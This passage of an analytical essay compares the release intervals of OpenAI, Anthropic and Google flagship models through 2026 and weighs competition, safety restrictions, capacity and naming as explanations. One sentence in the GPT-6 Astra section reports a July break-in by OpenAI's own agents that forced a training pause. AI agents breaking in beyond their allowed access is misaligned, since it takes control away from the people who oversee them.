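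| GPT-5.1, 12 Nov 2025 | 97 | Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 | 75 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 238 |
| GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 | 29 | Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | 55 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 | 93 |
| GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 | 84 | Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | 56 | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 Oct 2026 | 236 |
| GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | | |
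| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 42 | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-Nov 2026 | about 75 | Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | | |
| | | Fable 5.1, 1 Sep 2026 | 84 | | |
| | | Fable 5.2, 9 Nov 2026 | 69 | | |

The median interval is 76 days for OpenAI, 70 for Anthropic and 165 for Google.

Some of these choices are debatable. Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, is excluded because Anthropic described it as close to Fable 5 at half the price, but it did top one leaderboard. Counting it would split Anthropic's 84-day interval into 45 and 39 days. Counting OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with broad general ability, would split another 84-day interval into 56 and 28 days.

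Much of Google's apparent slowness comes from how it names its models. In May and June 2025 Google released two improved versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro under the same name, and called the second "a new version of our most powerful model". OpenAI or Anthropic might well have given each a new number. Counting both as separate releases would split the 238-day interval into 42, 30 and 166 days. Google also released four Flash models during its second long interval, which lasted 236 days. It described the first, Gemini 3.5 Flash, as its most intelligent model for sustained coding and agent work. Counting that model would split the interval into 89 and 147 days.

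### Close rivalry compared with a clear lead

No lab seems to have held a long public lead since the start of 2025. The closest case is the spring and early summer of 2026, when Anthropic had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that most customers could not use. The table compares that time with the periods before and after it.

| Period | Position of the three labs | Flagship releases | Releases per 30 days |
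|---|---|---|---|
| February to October 2025 | Lead hard to establish | 8 | 0.9 |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | Close rivalry | 7 | 1.4 |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic ahead with Mythos | 5 | 1.2 |
| August to November 2026 | Close rivalry | 5 | 1.2 |

The labs released flagships about as often when Anthropic was ahead as when the three were close. One more release between April and July would have made that period the busiest of the four. The rates also depend on where the periods begin and end. No lab released a flagship in August 2026, so starting the last period in September would raise its rate to 1.6.

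Anthropic's release intervals go against the prediction that a leader releases less often. Its two shortest intervals in the table, 42 days from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and 12 days from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, both fell in the months when it was ahead.

The dates also allow a rough test of whether labs respond to each other's releases. Of the 24 releases before GPT-6.2 Astra, eight were followed within 14 days by a flagship from either of the other two labs. If each lab had released at its average rate regardless of the others, the expected number would be about seven.

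That is close to what chance would produce. The test could miss a modest tendency to respond, since the number would have to reach about twelve to stand out clearly. It would also miss a lab that hears of a rival's plans and launches first. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into any two launches that fall in the same week.

### The launches of November and December 2025

GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 all came out within 29 days. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025) links GPT-5.2 to a reported alarm inside OpenAI after the success of Gemini 3. The 29 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are OpenAI's shortest interval in the table.

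OpenAI could hardly have trained a flagship model in a week, so GPT-5.2 must have been finished or nearly finished when the alarm was raised. The alarm may have brought the launch forward, but showing that would require knowing the launch date OpenAI had planned before Gemini 3 appeared.

Even if the alarm did change the date, the episode is better evidence for short intervals between close rivals than for the prediction about leaders with models in reserve. OpenAI was reacting to a rival that had caught up with it or passed it, and in the release model a lab in that position has a strong reason to sell whatever it has.

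Incremental training could explain the short interval equally well. A lab can train an existing model further much faster than it can build a new one, and judging by their names, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were probably both developments of GPT-5. The intervals also depend on which updates OpenAI chooses to number. It changed GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May without giving either a new number. If it had treated GPT-5.2 as an update to GPT-5.1, there would have been one interval of 113 days instead of one of 29 days and one of 84.

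Coincidence is also quite plausible. If releases fell at random at their average rate, about one in ten would begin a run of four within a month. The labs may also prefer to launch before the end of the year. None of the three released a flagship between 11 December 2025 and 5 February 2026.

Safety restrictions and scarce serving capacity explain little here, because both would normally delay a launch.

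### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

The best-known earlier case of a lab holding back a finished model is GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for months before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI had no close rival for most of that time, so either caution or a comfortable lead could explain the delay.

The same question arose in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced on 7 April that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, though Epoch was unsure how much better the model was at finding them.

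On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic described it as a model of the same class made safe for general use, with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to the weaker Opus 4.8.

A lack of competition does not explain this delay well. Seven months is about three steps of two and a half months each. In the price-war example, a lab whose public models are level with its rivals' would raise its profit from nothing to 0.70 of industry sales by releasing three steps at once. It should wait only if releasing costs a great deal. The seven months apply to one skill, and the general lead is smaller, but even a single step would have raised profit to 0.33 of industry sales.

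Anthropic's other releases also count against the idea that a leader saves up its advances to avoid the cost of separate launches. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos, and Opus 4.8 twelve days before Fable 5.

Safety is a better explanation. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered the model too dangerous to release. Anthropic also kept restrictions in place after the launch. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Mythos 5, which lacks the safeguards for general use, went only to selected partners. In November, Anthropic was still limiting access to Mythos 5.2. If it had been waiting only for a competitor, it would have had no reason to keep limiting access.

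Serving capacity probably mattered as well. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) says Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Anthropic still planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions after two weeks and bring it back once there was enough capacity.

Then the US government intervened. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. The same dispute affected OpenAI's next model. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US government sign off* reports that the model's wider release depended on official approval. OpenAI itself attributed the phased release to the model's greater capabilities and the limits of tests for dangerous ones. GPT-5.6 Sol reached ordinary subscribers on 9 July. The month between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence of how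 either lab responds to competition.

The clearest sign of competition came afterwards, when Anthropic announced that it would include Fable 5 permanently in its more expensive subscriptions from 20 July, with limits on use. Willison (2026), who writes about AI software, thought that GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps Kimi K3, had made the plan to remove it untenable. He also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back its training to free enough chips. If he is right, a rival's launch led Anthropic to widen access within days, even though this might slow its own research. The release models miss this kind of response because they treat an AI model as either on sale or not.

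### Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days later. Taboga reports that K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index at launch and that Opus 5 then took first place. Some commentators have speculated that American labs keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor advances. Taboga accepts that the sequence fits this strategy but adds that "no public evidence confirms it".

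Anthropic cannot have built Opus 5 in eight days, so it must already have had some unreleased work. That alone proves little, because every lab has an almost finished model shortly before a launch. The important question is whether Anthropic would have released Opus 5 on 24 July without K3.

Opus 5's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, limits how long Anthropic could have held the model before release. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the cutoff as May 2026. Unless Anthropic added recent text late in training, the initial training can't have ended before May, which leaves at most twelve weeks until the launch. Anthropic then had to train the model to follow instructions and test it for dangerous abilities. If that work took two months, Anthropic held the finished model for no more than a few weeks.

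Anthropic also launches models often. Across all its lines, from Haiku to Fable, it released 12 between the start of 2026 and 9 November, or one every 26 days on average. An eight-day period picked at random would include a Claude launch about a quarter of the time. A launch from at least one of the three American labs, soon enough to look like a response, was even more likely. Google, for instance, released Gemini 3.6 Flash five days after K3.

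Anthropic had a reason to release Opus 5 regardless of what Moonshot did. The model was nearly as good as Fable 5 and cheaper to run, so every customer who switched from Fable 5 freed chips when Anthropic was short of them.

The competitive explanation still has some support. K3 was no better than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it matched Opus 4.8 at a lower price. Opus 5 improved the part of Anthropic's range that K3 threatened. That is consistent with a lab defending its position, but also with a lab updating its second-best product.

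### The releases of autumn 2026

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development. Five days later it released Fable 5. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition for a similar mechanism, and the leaders of several labs spoke in favour of slowing down.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 2nd, and OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Meta updated its leading model in the same week. Gemini 4 Argon followed in October, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

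The calls may still have been sincere. The petition says that a lab would lose too much by slowing down alone, and the models of restraint imply the same. Many of the autumn's models were also already in training when the labs' leaders spoke, so an agreement reached in September might not affect releases until 2027.

Release dates reveal little about work inside a lab, as GPT-6 Astra shows. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the July break-in by OpenAI's own agents had forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI also delayed Astra for extra safety tests after finding that the model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Yet Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, well below OpenAI's median interval of 76 days. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace, but these intervals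 do not support that claim.

Cheaper incremental training cannot explain Astra, which OpenAI described as its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. Incremental training is a more likely explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed about 75 days later, although OpenAI's numbering is hard to interpret. The company used 6.1 for two models in its cheaper lines, Sol and Terra, and the next Astra appears to have been 6.2.

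A small change in the version number can also accompany a large advance. On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5.2 scored eight points more than Fable 5.1, which had come out 69 days earlier. The best score normally rises by four or five points in that time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also reports that the model's score rose from 32% to 49% on one coding test, and from 18% to 41% on a test of paid remote work.

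Google had no finished Gemini 4 to hold back in July 2026, so the long wait for the model is not clear evidence of a laggard that has stopped releasing at the frontier. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) remarked that month that Google seemed almost quiet next to Anthropic and OpenAI, but Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reports that Google was still doing the model's initial training. A change of management may also have slowed the work. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* reports that both of Gemini's technical leads left on the day Google put a new executive in charge.

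Safety restrictions now affect part of almost every launch. OpenAI reserves Astra's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a version of Argon for cyber defence that only approved customers can use. A single release date therefore applies to less of what a lab has built than it did in 2025.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

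The same release date can fit several explanations, but each implies something different about what happened before it.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A rival's launch | The model was ready well before its release, and the lab changed the date after the rival's launch |
| Safety restrictions | The release closely followed the end of testing or an official approval |
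| Scarce serving capacity | The release followed the arrival of new chips, or the lab limited use at first |
| Cheaper incremental training | Training was short and started from the previous model |
| Version naming | Independent scores also rose between named releases |
| Coincidence | The lab had fixed the date before its rival's launch |

The most useful evidence would be the dates when each lab finished training and testing its models, but labs rarely publish them. The little that is known gives only rough limits.

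| Model | What is known | Time until general release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Initial training ended in August 2022 | About 7 months |
| Mythos-class models | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 | At least 9 weeks |
| Claude Opus 5 | Training data runs to May 2026 | Probably at most 12 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Initial training was under way in late July 2026 | Less than 12 weeks |

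Opus 5 and Argon seem to have reached the public much faster than GPT-4 did. Closer rivalry could be the reason, but labs may also have become quicker at testing, and two models are not enough to tell.

Public notices sometimes hint at a lab's plans. Anthropic says in *Model deprecations* that it retires old models to make room for new ones and gives customers at least 60 days' notice. On 14 April 2026 it announced that it would retire Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on 15 June, which turned out to be six days after Fable 5's launch. If Anthropic was making room for Fable 5, it was planning a June launch before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. But both old models were about a year old by then, so the retirement may have been routine.

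### The verdict on each prediction

**The record partly supports the prediction that labs at parity release often, with small advances.** OpenAI and Anthropic have been close rivals, and each has typically released a flagship every ten or eleven weeks. This is weak support, because both kept much the same pace while Anthropic was ahead with Mythos. The prediction of small advances looks doubtful, since Fable 5.2 delivered about four months of progress at the average rate in little more than two months. The record can't show whether more rivals shorten the intervals between releases, because the same three labs competed throughout.

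**The prediction that releases become rarer and larger as a public lead widens can't be tested yet.** No lab has held a public lead for long enough. The closest substitute is Anthropic's experience with Mythos, where the answer depends on which releases one compares. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes an Anthropic engineer who thought Fable 5 was the biggest step since Opus 4.5. Fable 5 came 197 days after Opus 4.5, which would fit a rare, large release, but only 12 days after Opus 4.8. OpenAI's behaviour in 2023 fits the prediction better, since it was clearly ahead after GPT-4 and took almost eight months to release the successor, GPT-4 Turbo, though training a new version was probably harder then.

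**The prediction that leaders release finished models soon after a rival closes in can't be tested so far.** Flagship releases follow each other about as often as they would by chance. Opus 5 is the best candidate for a finished model that was held back, but the twelve-week limit leaves little time for Anthropic to have held it. Training and testing dates for even five or six launches would make this prediction much easier to judge.

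**Laggards should release less at the frontier and skip models that would only match the leader.** The first part of this prediction can't be tested, because none of the three labs has given up. The release record contradicts the second part. Argon was only as good as a model Anthropic had released six weeks earlier, and Kimi K3 entered in third place. The prediction assumed fierce price competition between similar products. Google and Moonshot evidently expected to find customers without having the best model, which suggests that AI models are less interchangeable than the price-war example assumes.
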